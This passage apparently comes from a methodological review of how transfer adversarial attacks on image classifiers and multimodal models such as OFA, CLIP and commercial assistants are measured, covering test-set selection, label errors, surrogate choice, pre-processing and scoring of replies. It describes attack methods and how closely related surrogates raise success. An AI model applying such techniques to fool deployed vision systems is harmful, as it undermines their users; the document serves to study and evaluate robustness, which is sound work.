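Here object(x) is 1 inside the object and 0 elsewhere, k ∗ x applies an edge filter, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, and C, H and W are the image's number of colour channels, height and width. An image with a low score should be easy to attack. In four examples, a transfer attack from a ResNet-50 left the victim's confidence in the true class at about 98% for the two images with high scores, and below 1% for the two with low scores. Computing the score requires no access to the victim. In tests with several kinds of attack, picking the images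 with the lowest scores gave higher success rates than picking at random.

Liang and colleagues suggest that an image of a small or faint object is hard to classify even before an attack, so it lies close to the boundary between two classes and a small change can move it across. If they are right, a filter that removes every image at least one model misclassifies also removes many of the images most vulnerable to attack. A success rate measured on the remaining images will then understate how often the attack works on ordinary photographs.

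Adding a victim can also change the comparison between the others. Take 800 images that A and B both classify correctly, of which 600 are easy and 200 hard. The figures are invented:

| | Easy images flipped | Hard images flipped | Flip rate, all 800 | Flip rate, 600 easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim A | 60 | 120 | 22.5% | 10% |
| Victim B | 120 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

On all 800 images, A looks slightly more vulnerable. If the tester adds a third, weaker victim that gets every hard image wrong, the shared set shrinks to the 600 easy images, and B looks twice as vulnerable as A, although neither model nor the attack has changed. The least accurate victim removes the most images, so adding an old network such as AlexNet to a study of modern models could by itself remove close to half of them.

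### The usual ImageNet test sets

Studies that appear to use the same kind of test set often choose their images differently:

| Study | Images | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | Photographs from a 2017 competition, with labels from a classifier that people then checked |
| Yu and colleagues | 5,000 | Validation images that all seven surrogates classify correctly |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | Validation images that all victims classify correctly |
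| Nakka and Alahi | 5,000 | Validation images, including many that some victims get wrong |

The 1,000-image set comes from a contest at the 2017 NeurIPS conference (then called NIPS), described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018). The organisers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, so that entrants couldn't fit their methods to familiar images. They labelled the photographs with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring.

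If the checkers kept only images that the ImageNet classifier had labelled correctly, the set favours images that are easy for that classifier, and perhaps for similar models.

Researchers have used the development images in many papers on transfer attacks since 2017, often to compare methods or choose settings, so the images no longer protect against overfitting as the organisers intended.

The images have also been public long enough to have ended up in the training data of models that learn from the web. Even within ImageNet, some images appear in both the training and validation sets, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports. OFA's developers removed validation and test images from their pretraining data, but not every developer of a large model describes such a check. A model trained on a photograph may classify it more confidently, which could raise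 the model's clean accuracy and perhaps make that image harder to attack. None of the transfer studies described so far measures this effect, so its size and direction are unknown.

### Wrong labels and several right answers

Every measure so far relies on the label y being the only correct answer, but on ImageNet it often isn't. The dataset's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class, then asked people whether the class was present. As Beyer and colleagues point out, a label can seem reasonable until one sees the alternatives. One picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa. Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are almost impossible to tell apart.

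Beyer and colleagues had five people judge each proposed label. This left 57,553 labels for 46,837 images, and they dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left. About 29% of the relabelled images contained several objects or belonged to a class with a near-synonym.

The newest and most thorough relabelling comes from Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators went through the whole validation set, drawing boxes around the objects a viewer notices immediately. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have more than one valid label, and 3.8% contain nothing from the 1,000 classes.

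*Flaws of ImageNet* cites a label error rate of about 20%, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) found that roughly 40% of images in 625 selected classes had several valid labels. Estimates differ partly because researchers checked different classes and annotators had different thresholds for ignoring small objects.

These faults can inflate an attack's success rate. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard and a desk. If an attack changes the victim's prediction from "computer mouse" to "computer keyboard", that counts as a success, although the new label is also correct. If the victim already predicts "computer keyboard" before the attack, the error rate counts the image as a success for the attacker, while the flip rate and shared-set accuracy leave it out. If an image's label is wrong but the victim has learned to predict it, an attack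 that changes the prediction to the correct label also counts as a success.

Many of a strong model's apparent mistakes may be valid answers. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a study in which nearly half of the remaining errors on images with several labels turned out to be valid. OFA-Large misclassifies about 144 images in 1,000. If a quarter of those answers were valid, the error rate would count 36 correct answers as attack successes, even though the model gave them before any attack.

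Faults in ImageNet's labels affect some victim models more than others. With Volkov and colleagues' new labels, accuracy rose by at most 1.2 percentage points for models trained on ImageNet labels, but by 5–6 points for multimodal language models. This is likely because models trained on the original labels learn which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Beyer and colleagues found clear signs of this in the "desktop computer" class, where most pictures also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model choosing at random among the valid labels would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. Comparing victims by their error rate on the original labels will therefore make multimodal language models look more vulnerable than they are.

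One remedy is to give each image a set Lᵢ of valid labels, and to count a success only when the victim moves from a valid answer to an invalid one:

f(xᵢ) ∈ Lᵢ and f(x′ᵢ) ∉ Lᵢ

Changing only the scoring would still be unfair to the attacker. The usual loss pushes the image away from the single label y, so the attack may end at another valid label when it could have reached an invalid one. A fair test would push the image away from every label in Lᵢ. Volkov and colleagues also warn that accepting any of several labels makes the task easier, so the results aren't comparable with older single-label figures. For this reason, they also test models on crops that contain only one annotated object. Even these sets will contain some mistakes, because the annotators weren't experts on every animal species and the labels are still being checked.

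### One score for many victims

When a paper attacks several victims, it usually reports the average. Suppose that an attack has flip rates of 90%, 60% and 10% against three victims on the same images. The mean is 53.3%, which doesn't describe any of them. The lowest rate is 10%, which matters to an attacker who might face any of the three. The share of images that fool all three can't be higher than 10%. For any attack on a shared set of images:

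share fooling all victims ≤ lowest rate ≤ mean rate

Yu and colleagues' strictest protocol uses the share of images that fool every victim. This measure helps find perturbations that work on all victims, but it can't be used to tell which victim is weak.

The average fooling rate depends heavily on which victim models the tester includes. Nakka and Alahi's best attack averaged 64.35% across 41 models, with individual rates ranging from 16.32% for ViT-B/16 to 98.64% for DLA, a convolutional network. The average would probably have been higher with more convolutional networks and lower with more plain vision transformers.

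Someone comparing victims needs to summarise over attacks instead, and the 2017 competition shows how much the choice of summary matters. Its organisers ran 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks against 107 defences, with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. They ranked each defence by its average accuracy and later computed its accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

| Rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack |
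|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |

The winning defence failed on almost nine images in ten against one of the attacks, while the defence with the best worst-case result came 24th. The ranking used an average that included many weak attacks, as well as targeted attacks, which rarely succeeded. Averages also hid differences between attacks. The two best untargeted attacks fooled the defences 78.2% and 77.7% of the time on average, but against the defence that resisted each one best, the first succeeded only 13.6% of the time and the second 34.1%.

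Later attacks make the winner's average look even less informative. The winning team trained a network on FGSM and I-FGSM examples to remove perturbations before classification. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, this method has an error rate of 5.9% under I-FGSM but 98.1% under OPS.

A worst-case figure can also understate the victim's vulnerability. The competition's organisers looked for the one attack that did the most damage over the whole dataset, but different attacks may fool a victim on different images. If two attacks each fool it on 30% of images, and both succeed on the same 10%, then at least one succeeds on 50%. This combined rate is a better lower bound on the victim's vulnerability. A single transfer attempt would still succeed only 30% of the time, because the attacker doesn't know which attack will work on which image. The combined rate can rise but not fall as the tester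 adds attacks, so a fair comparison has to use the same attacks on every victim.

Li and colleagues average the victims' accuracy for each surrogate, then report the mean, lowest and highest of these averages. The mean is the accuracy to expect against an attacker who picks a surrogate without knowing which is best, and the lowest is the accuracy against one who happens to pick the best.

### Targeted and untargeted success

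For a targeted attack with chosen class tᵢ, the usual measure is:

targeted success rate = #{f(x′ᵢ) = tᵢ} / N

Targeted success rates avoid many of the problems caused by faulty labels and errors on clean images, as long as the target class isn't already visible in the image. The formula doesn't use the true label, and a victim model rarely predicts the target class by accident.

They are also much lower against some victims. Wang and colleagues tested the image-transformation attack L2T in both forms, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

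| Victim | Untargeted error rate | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swin | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| ViT | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Adversarially trained model | 48.6% | 0.2% |

The targeted attack ran for 300 steps and the untargeted one for 10, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a target. For the adversarially trained model, most of the gap probably comes from ordinary mistakes, which count as untargeted successes but not as targeted ones. Those mistakes can't explain the whole gap, because if the model's clean error rate is 39.1%, the untargeted attack would still have flipped about 16% of its correct answers. The perturbations caused some new errors in this model but almost never made it give the target answer.

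Most targeted attacks in the benchmark succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against this model. The exception was OPS, which succeeded on 45.2%, a higher rate than it had against seven of the eight undefended models. Wang and colleagues don't explain this result, which seems to conflict with their comment that all the targeted attacks had limited success against defences.

In the 2017 competition, the best targeted attack scored 40.2%, about half the score of the best untargeted attack, and every targeted attack scored zero against at least one defence. The winning team had found no transfer in its own targeted tests, so it built its entry to attack several widely used models directly. When nearly every targeted attack scores close to zero, targeted success rates can't distinguish a model that resists attacks well from one that is only hard to push toward a chosen class, so untargeted flip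 rates are more useful for comparing models.

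## How closely the surrogate is related to the victim

An attacker who guesses which public model a developer fine-tuned can use that model as the surrogate. The attack is still literally black-box, because the attacker never sees the victim's final weights, but this attacker knows far more than one facing an unknown model.

How much a surrogate built from the public weights helps the attacker depends on how far fine-tuning moved the victim's weights. If the developer froze the encoder and trained only a linear head, the attacker already has every weight that turns the image into features. The attack is then close to white-box, and it reduced the accuracy of Pulfer and colleagues' frozen DINOv2 to 0.2%. After full fine-tuning, every weight can differ from the public version, and in published results the attacks range from almost always succeeding to almost always failing. "Grey-box" would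 be a better name for both cases.

### Attacking OFA from its own pretrained weights

The most direct evidence about OFA comes from Yin and colleagues (2023), who used the public pretrained model as the surrogate and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet as the victim. They ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 16/255 on 5,000 validation images that the victim classified correctly. They changed only the image, because OFA's ImageNet instruction is fixed. On other tasks, their full method also changes words and queries the victim to see whether the attack needs to continue.

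Their image attack, the block-wise similarity attack (BSA), uses no class labels. It minimises this loss:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(aᵢⱼ(x), aᵢⱼ(x′)) + Σₖ Σₜ cos(bₖₜ(x, s), bₖₜ(x′, s))

In the first sum, aᵢⱼ is the j-th feature vector from block i of OFA's ResNet. In the second, bₖₜ is the t-th image vector from layer k of the transformer encoder, which also takes the instruction s as input. A low L means the altered image's features no longer resemble the original's at any stage of either encoder. The loss does not use the decoder.

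Yin and colleagues compared BSA with three older feature attacks, and repeated the test on a version of OFA fine-tuned for captioning:

| Attack | What it does to the surrogate's features | ImageNet success rate | Captioning, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 145.43 |
| DR | Makes them more uniform | 10.43% | 95.52 |
| FDA | Weakens those that support the current answer and strengthens the rest | 12.31% | 55.75 |
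| SSP | Pushes them away from the original | 19.44% | 23.54 |
| BSA | Pushes them away from the original in every block of both encoders | 41.35% | 2.16 |

The ImageNet figures are flip rates. (The number of images can't have been exactly 5,000, because 41.35% of 5,000 is 2,067.5.)

BSA almost destroyed the captions but left nearly 59% of the class labels unchanged. One likely reason is that the captioning model stayed closer to the surrogate. Wang and colleagues, who developed OFA, fine-tuned it for captioning for five epochs, the first two at a learning rate of 0.00001, and for ImageNet for 32 epochs at 0.00005. Captioning was also one of the pretraining tasks, while naming ImageNet classes was not. But CIDEr and a flip rate measure different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

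Yin and colleagues left out the usual attacks based on class scores. Those attacks need the probability that the surrogate gives to the true class, and a pretrained model often has a different output head from the fine-tuned one, or none at all. That is a good reason to omit them for most models, but a weaker one for OFA, which keeps the same decoder and vocabulary when it is fine-tuned. An attacker could alter an image to lower the probability that the pretrained OFA outputs "golden retriever". This might work badly because the pretrained model wasn't trained to answer with ImageNet's class names, but the paper doesn't test it.

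An attacker could also fine-tune their own copy of OFA on ImageNet. The script is in OFA-Sys, the developers' code repository, with an estimated running time of about 80 hours on 16 A100 graphics cards. The resulting surrogate would have the same starting weights, training images and output format as the victim, so BSA's 41.35% is probably well below what a determined attacker could reach.

Yin and colleagues don't say which of OFA's five sizes they attacked, but they do say that public pretrained and fine-tuned models exist for every task they test. In OFA-Sys' *Checkpoints*, the list of models available for download, only OFA-Large has a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the ImageNet victim was probably OFA-Large. Their released code covers only the attacks on BLIP and CLIP, so it can't confirm this. The captioning victim may have been smaller, since its score on unaltered images is closest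 to OFA-Base's. No published transfer test appears to name OFA-Large as the victim.

If the victim was the downloadable OFA-Large, its clean accuracy was about 85.0%, slightly below the 85.6% in the OFA paper. Counting every error would then have given 15 + 0.85 × 41.35, or about 50%.

It's also unclear how much the shared weights contributed, because Yin and colleagues didn't attack OFA from any other surrogate. Their results on CLIP show that shared weights don't guarantee success. They added a linear head to two CLIP image encoders and fine-tuned them to read house numbers. With the public encoder as the surrogate, BSA fooled the ResNet-50 version on 84.98% of images but the ViT-B/16 version on only 15.74%.

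Momentum and input diversity, the usual aids to transfer, seem to matter less when surrogate and victim are this closely related. Against ViLT, another vision-language model, BSA succeeded on 65.20% of questions about images. Adding momentum raised this to 65.40%, and adding input diversity raised it to 65.94%. By contrast, either one can double the success rate between unrelated models. Yin and colleagues didn't repeat this check on OFA.

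### Does a larger model resist better?

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, studied the same situation with vision transformers. The attacker has the public pretrained model, and the victim is a version fine-tuned on another dataset, such as photographs of food or house numbers. The budget is 10/255. For layer k, the attack measures the average similarity between the original and altered features:

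Sₖ = (1/n) Σₜ cos(fₖ(x)ₜ, fₖ(x′)ₜ)

Here fₖ(x)ₜ is the feature vector at position t, and n is the number of positions. The attack first runs for three steps to lower S₁, the similarity in the first layer. If S₁ falls below 0.25, the attack stops. Otherwise it starts again, attacks every layer between one third of the way up and the top, and finds the four with the lowest similarity. It then makes a new adversarial image by attacking those four layers for 20 steps. Choosing the layers requires only the surrogate, although Zheng and colleagues tuned each method's settings and reported its best result.

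The search matters because the weak layers depend on how the model was pretrained. They were the first three in MAE, the seventh to ninth in DINO (DINOv2's predecessor), and the last two in AugReg, a set of models trained on labelled images. PAP, an older attack that adds the same pattern to every image and works mainly on early layers, averaged 94.74% success against fully fine-tuned MAE models but 23.02% against DINO models. With the full search, the Downstream Transfer Attack reached 94.77% against MAE and 88.13% against DINO, so testing only with PAP would have made the DINO models seem robust.

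To test whether size matters, Zheng and colleagues attacked small, base and large AugReg models after full fine-tuning on four datasets. The average success rates were:

| Attack | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream Transfer Attack | 93.07% | 88.25% | 75.25% |
| NRDM (distorts one fixed layer) | 74.41% | 91.15% | 58.23% |
| PAP | 16.78% | 20.66% | 4.75% |

All three attacks did worst against ViT-Large. In the first row, resistance also grows steadily with size, but the figure for ViT-Base is doubtful. The paper's main results include what should be the same model on the same datasets, and there the attack averages 95.15%, more than against ViT-Small. PAP's figures for ViT-Base also match the main results for DINO instead of AugReg, so someone may have copied the wrong row. NRDM also did better against ViT-Base than against ViT-Small.

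These success rates include images the models would misclassify even without an attack, but such mistakes can't explain much of that drop. The success rate fell most on CIFAR-10 (from 92.56% to 71.54% between ViT-Small and ViT-Large) and on house numbers (from 81.46% to 41.12%). The fine-tuned ViT-Base misclassifies only 1.4% and 3.2% of the unaltered images in those datasets. The paper doesn't give clean accuracy for the other two sizes, but they would have to be far less accurate to explain gaps this large.

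Still, this is weak evidence that larger models resist these attacks better. The surrogate was always the victim's own pretrained version, so it grew with the victim, and a larger surrogate may be harder to attack with the same few steps. The attack also used four layers at every size, although ViT-Large has 24 layers and the others have 12. Mahmood and colleagues' white-box attack, which had a larger budget, reduced a ViT-L/16's accuracy to zero. Running a white-box attack on each fine-tuned model would show whether the large one is harder to fool even when attacked directly, or only when the attack is computed on its pretrained weights.

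The method of fine-tuning can matter more than size. Zheng and colleagues adapted the same DINO model to house numbers in three ways and attacked each version from the public weights:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.3% | 37.09% |
| LoRA | 97.04% | 78.00% |
| AdaptFormer (small added modules) | 96.27% | 90.28% |

All three versions are about equally accurate on unaltered images. AdaptFormer, like LoRA, doesn't change the original weights, which keeps the victim's features closer to the surrogate's. Zheng and colleagues measured this similarity directly, and also found that the pretrained and fine-tuned models' features were more alike on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which suggests that fine-tuning tends to preserve the weaknesses the attack exploits.

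Averaged over ten datasets and three kinds of pretraining, though, the attack succeeded almost as often against fully fine-tuned models (93.11%) as against those tuned with LoRA (95.22%). Two differences may explain why Pulfer and colleagues' fully fine-tuned MAE kept 87.3% accuracy. Their perturbations were much smaller, typically 2.6 levels out of 255, where Zheng and colleagues allowed 10. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and more fine-tuning data probably moves the weights further. OFA's 41.35% falls between these results, with ImageNet fine-tuning but a large perturbation budget.

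Sharing weights also helps the attacker less when those weights come from adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained transformer and attacked it using its public version as the surrogate. Attack success stayed well below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA.

### Five degrees of relation

Starting weights are one of several things two models can have in common. The table grades the possibilities by how closely the models are related, each with an example of a surrogate that an attacker might use against OFA-Large on ImageNet.

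| Degree of relation | Example of a surrogate | What it shares with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Pretrained OFA-Large | Everything up to fine-tuning |
| Same pretraining data | OFA-Base | Images, texts and pretraining tasks, in a smaller model |
| Same architecture | UniTAB | A ResNet feeding a transformer encoder and decoder |
| Same training labels | A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | The 1,000 classes and their labelled images |
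| None | A zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 | Nothing by design, though some web images may overlap |

The order is rough, and the degrees of relatedness overlap. OFA-Base also has nearly the same architecture as OFA-Large, and the ResNet-50 resembles OFA's convolutional blocks. The pretrained OFA-Large shares the victim's starting weights but was not trained on ImageNet's labels, and the opposite is true of the ResNet-50. A surrogate that the attacker fine-tunes from OFA-Large shares both the starting weights and the training on ImageNet's labels.

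It isn't certain that shared pretraining data matters more than shared architecture. Hu and colleagues' tests suggest that pretraining data matters more, while Inkawhich and colleagues' tests suggest that architecture does. An experiment to settle this would have to vary one while holding the other fixed, and control for model size.

A victim model's name may not show that it shares an image encoder with the surrogate. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) notes that LLaVA-1.5, OpenFlamingo and the ViT-L version of BLIP-2 all contain OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder, so a paper that attacks all three from that encoder has tested one set of image weights three times. The version that *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* calls BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL, after its language model, uses a larger encoder, EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), which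 reports severe damage to BLIP-2's captions at a budget of 8/255, uses a version that combines Flan-T5-XL with a ViT-L. Even the full name "BLIP-2 Flan-T5-XL" therefore doesn't identify the image encoder, which readers need to know to judge how close the surrogate was.

### Why one surrogate isn't enough

Suppose a tester has three victims and, for each, a surrogate that is closely related to it. The flip rates below are invented:

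| Victim | Surrogate related to A | Surrogate related to B | Surrogate related to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 75% |

In the first column, A looks very vulnerable and B looks the safest of the three. The second column reverses A and B. The third shows that C is about as easy to fool as the others. But a careful tester who used only the first two surrogates would conclude that C is the robust one, because neither surrogate is like C and so neither fools it more than 20% of the time.

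Tests are particularly at risk of overstating the resistance of unusual models. ResNets and plain vision transformers are the standard surrogates, so most tests include a close relative of any victim from those families. OFA-Large has a mixed design and a decoder, so it could score well against attacks from all the standard surrogates without being any more resistant than other models.

Conversely, a tester who attacks OFA from its own pretrained weights, but a vision transformer only from a ResNet-50, will make OFA look less robust merely because the tester had a more closely related surrogate for it. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, changing the surrogate shifted ViT-L/16's result by more than OFA's entire 41.35%.

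A full table also makes it easier to spot results that don't measure transfer. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists seven victims for several surrogates, with the white-box results in grey. All the methods did substantially worse on models they hadn't used as surrogates. Averaging a whole row would have made that difference harder to see.

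For example, Fenaux and colleagues compared ordinary and defended models, excluding the surrogates from the victims. These are the average error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, a variant of VT, at a budget of 4/255. The brackets show how many percentage points the attack added.

| Victims | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 ordinary models | 24.22% | 58.16% (+33.94) | 34.84% (+10.62) |
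| 17 defended models | 28.34% | 30.01% (+1.67) | 36.41% (+8.07) |

The defended models appear almost immune when the attack uses only the ordinary surrogate. They have a higher error rate than the ordinary models when it uses only the defended surrogate, because they make more mistakes without an attack, but the attack raises their error rate by about 2.5 points less. With whichever surrogate adds more errors for each group, the attack adds 33.94 points to the ordinary models' error rate and 8.07 to the defended models'. The defences help, but by less than the middle column suggests.

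The averages don't separate victims by architecture, so they can't show how much a ResNet surrogate gains from attacking another ResNet. Fenaux and colleagues checked whether a more robust surrogate transfers better to defended victims, using ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, as surrogates. For each attack, the correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness matters little, but with only ten surrogates, correlations of that size don't rule out a real effect.

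An attacker can also change how closely a surrogate is related to the victim. LGV trains the surrogate further, and Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the high learning rate it uses may undo the surrogate's defence. When both attacks started from the same defended surrogate, LGV raised the ordinary victims' error rate by 30.76 points, about three times as much as VNI-FGSM did.

They then asked how much it helps an attacker to know whether the victim is defended. They modeled this as a game in which attacker and defender each pick an ordinary or a defended model, with the error rates in the table as the attacker's score. If neither knows the other's choice, the attacker does best by using a defended surrogate about 95% of the time. The defender does best by deploying a defended model about 78% of the time, partly because ordinary models make fewer mistakes without an attack. With these strategies,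 the expected error rate is 36.07%. If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker always uses a defended surrogate, and the rate rises to 36.41%.

Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can harm security. The harm is small, at 0.34 points here and at most 1.04 points for any of the nine attacks on either ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Using the wrong kind of surrogate has a much larger effect, weakening the attack by 6.4 points against the defended models and 23.3 points against the ordinary ones.

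## How the image is prepared and how the answer is read

A transfer attack produces an image file, and the victim responds with a list of scores or a piece of text. Software rounds the pixel values and compresses, resizes and crops the image before the victim processes it. The tester then decides whether the response is wrong. Either stage can change the success rate even when the attack, surrogate and victim stay the same.

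### From the saved file to the model's input

Attack code usually works with fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers, so saving an adversarial image changes each value by up to half a level. That hardly matters when the attack's budget is 16 levels, but it is a quarter of a budget of 2. Rounding can't push a pixel past the budget if the original values and the budget are whole numbers. For example, if a pixel may rise to 136 at most, 135.7 rounds to 136, which is still allowed.

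The file format can matter more. PNG preserves every pixel value exactly, while JPEG divides the image into small blocks, represents each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. This can erase part of a perturbation and can also push some pixels outside the budget. *Omni-Attack* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sometimes applies simulated JPEG compression while making its images, so its attack may lose less effectiveness than others when a service compresses uploads.

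Most classifiers then resize and crop the image. In TA-Bench, for example, a ResNet-50 victim resizes it to 256 × 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224, which discards 23% of the area and any perturbation there.

Li and colleagues found that earlier papers had often skipped these steps and given the victim adversarial images without any pre-processing, or had only resized them. To measure the effect, they attacked a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and tested the images on their other models. The victims' average accuracy was 86.16% without pre-processing and 87.79% when each victim used its own. On TA-Bench, which contains only images that every victim normally classifies correctly, skipping the pre-processing raised the average error rate from 12.21% to 13.84%, an increase of about 13%.

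Li and colleagues saw the same tendency with other surrogates and attacks. But some of the difference may be unrelated to the attack, because a model may also make a few more mistakes on unaltered images when they aren't cropped as usual. Testing the clean images with and without the usual crop would show how many more.

The last step is normalisation, which subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. This preserves the perturbation but changes its units. The usual ImageNet settings divide the red channel by 0.229, so a tester who mistakenly applies a budget of 16/255 after this step allows that channel to change by only 3.7 levels (16 × 0.229) instead of 16. The victim will then look much more robust than it is.

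### Victims with different input sizes

Resizing treats the image and the perturbation separately. If R stands for the resizing, x for the original image and δ for the perturbation, then, apart from rounding:

R(x + δ) = R(x) + R(δ)

When an image is resized, each new pixel is a weighted average of neighbouring old pixels. If two neighbours both changed by +16 levels, their average also changes by +16, but if one changed by +16 and the other by −16, their average stays the same. Resizing therefore preserves broad patterns but weakens fine ones, and two victim models that resize differently receive different perturbations from the same file.

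OFA-Large takes 480 × 480 pixel images, while many of the usual surrogates and victims take 224 × 224. If an attacker makes an image at the smaller size, OFA's software enlarges it by a factor of 2.14 in each direction. A pattern that fits one 16-pixel patch of a ViT-B/16 then extends over more than two of OFA's patches in each direction. The enlarged photograph is also blurrier than OFA's normal input, which may lower the model's accuracy even without an attack.

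The opposite happens when an attacker makes the image at 480 × 480 and sends it to a victim with a 224-pixel input. Each new pixel replaces about 4.6 old ones. If the old pixels had changed by 16 levels in random directions and the software averaged them all, the typical change would shrink to about 16/√4.6, or 7.5 levels. Real perturbations aren't random, so the change could shrink by more or less than this.

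A low success rate against OFA could therefore mean that the model resists the perturbation, or that much of the perturbation never reached it. A few checks can help separate the two:

- Unaltered images, sent through exactly the same route, show how much accuracy the model loses to resizing alone.
- Comparing the prepared versions of the original and the altered image, before normalisation, shows how large a change the model actually received.
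- The tester can put an adversarial image through the victim's resizing and cropping, return it to its old size and show it to the surrogate again. If it no longer fools even the surrogate, the preparation has probably destroyed the attack.

The last check detects lost detail, but not the effect of showing the model a pattern at a different scale. Measuring that effect requires the same model in two input sizes. *Omni-Attack*, for example, lists versions of CLIP ViT-H/14 for 224 and 378 pixels among its surrogates. Using both as victims would come close to isolating the effect of input size, although their weights may differ too.

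A test of how well a deployed system withstands attack should keep the system's pre-processing in place, because it is part of the defence. Pre-processing becomes a problem when a paper credits the model with resistance that comes from resizing the image.

### From the model's output to a class

A fixed classifier head predicts the class with the highest score, but with CLIP, the wording of the class names can also decide whether an attack succeeds. In an invented example, an attacked photograph labelled "goose" has a similarity of 0.24 to "goose" and 0.25 to "drake" when bare class names are used, so the attack succeeds. When several phrases are averaged for each class, the similarities are 0.26 and 0.25, so the attack fails. Such small differences can matter in practice because attacks often leave an image close to a decision boundary.

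With OFA, the tester can keep the developers' restriction to ImageNet's class names or leave the model free to write anything. Suppose that OFA gives these probabilities for the attacked goose:

| Answer | Probability | ImageNet class name? |
|---|---|---|
| duck | 40% | No |
| goose | 30% | Yes |
| drake | 10% | Yes |

When OFA can answer freely, it answers "duck", and a tester who requires the exact label counts the attack as successful. Restricting OFA to the class names changes its answer to "goose", the correct label, so the attack fails. The restriction can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the probabilities were 50% for "bird", 12% for "drake" and 10% for "goose", the free answer would be "bird", which is correct but vague, while the restricted answer would be "drake", which is wrong.

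The length of the names also matters, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A one-token name with a probability of 48% ranks above a two-token name whose tokens have probabilities of 50% and 90%, which multiply to 45%. Some software corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the second name a score of 67% and ranks it first.

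The restricted version is fairer for comparisons with ordinary classifiers because every victim chooses from the same list, but the free version is closer to what a user would see. Counting how often the free answer isn't a class name on clean and attacked images would show how much the restriction matters in each case.

### One image, several verdicts

Multimodal assistants reply in sentences, so the tester has to interpret them, which can be hard. For example, Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a toy fire engine to make models describe geese on water, then recorded the replies. The table applies three possible scoring rules to four of those replies.

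| Victim | What the reply mentions | Must say "goose" or "geese" | Ducks also count | Ducks count, but no toy or fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | Canada geese, a colourful platform or boat | Success | Success | Success |
| GPT-5.4 | Ducks, a colourful dock | Failure | Success | Success |
| Gemini 3.1 | A duck on top of a toy-like structure | Failure | Success | Failure |
| Seed 2.0 | A Canada goose, a play structure like a fire truck | Success | Success | Failure |

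The attack succeeds on two, four or two of these models, depending on the rule used, and the two rules that give the same total count different pairs of models as fooled.

Synonyms cause a similar problem in untargeted attacks. Seed 2.0 mentions a "fire truck", and a program that searches only for "fire engine" would wrongly count that answer as a miss.

Broader terms are harder still to score. *On Evaluating the Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, by Li, Yang and colleagues, gives the example of a bird eating an apple, where the attacked model wrote "food" instead of "apple", and considers this a minimal change in meaning. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), formally defines an attack as transferring whenever the victim's output differs from the label. Taken literally, this definition would count "food" as a successful attack, and even a correct description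 in different words.

### Keywords and similarity scores

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scores its targeted attack, M-Attack, in two ways. For the first, the researchers gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o then looked for these in the victim's description of the attacked image, and was told to accept similar words, such as "chew" for "bite". The researchers checked a fifth of its decisions by hand. They report how often a description matched at least one keyword, about half of them, or all of them.

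For the second measure, the victim describes both the attacked image and the target picture, and a language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. With sᵢ as the rating for image i, τ as the threshold and N as the number of images:

ASR(τ) = #{sᵢ > τ} / N

Li, Zhao and colleagues set τ at 0.3. Their instructions to the judge describe scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme. These are their results for 100 images at a budget of 16/255:

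| Victim | At least one keyword | About half | All | Similarity above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 54% | 13% | 95% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 53% | 15% | 95% |
| o1 | 83% | 67% | 20% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75% | 53% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 18% | 3% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30% | 16% | 3% | 37% |

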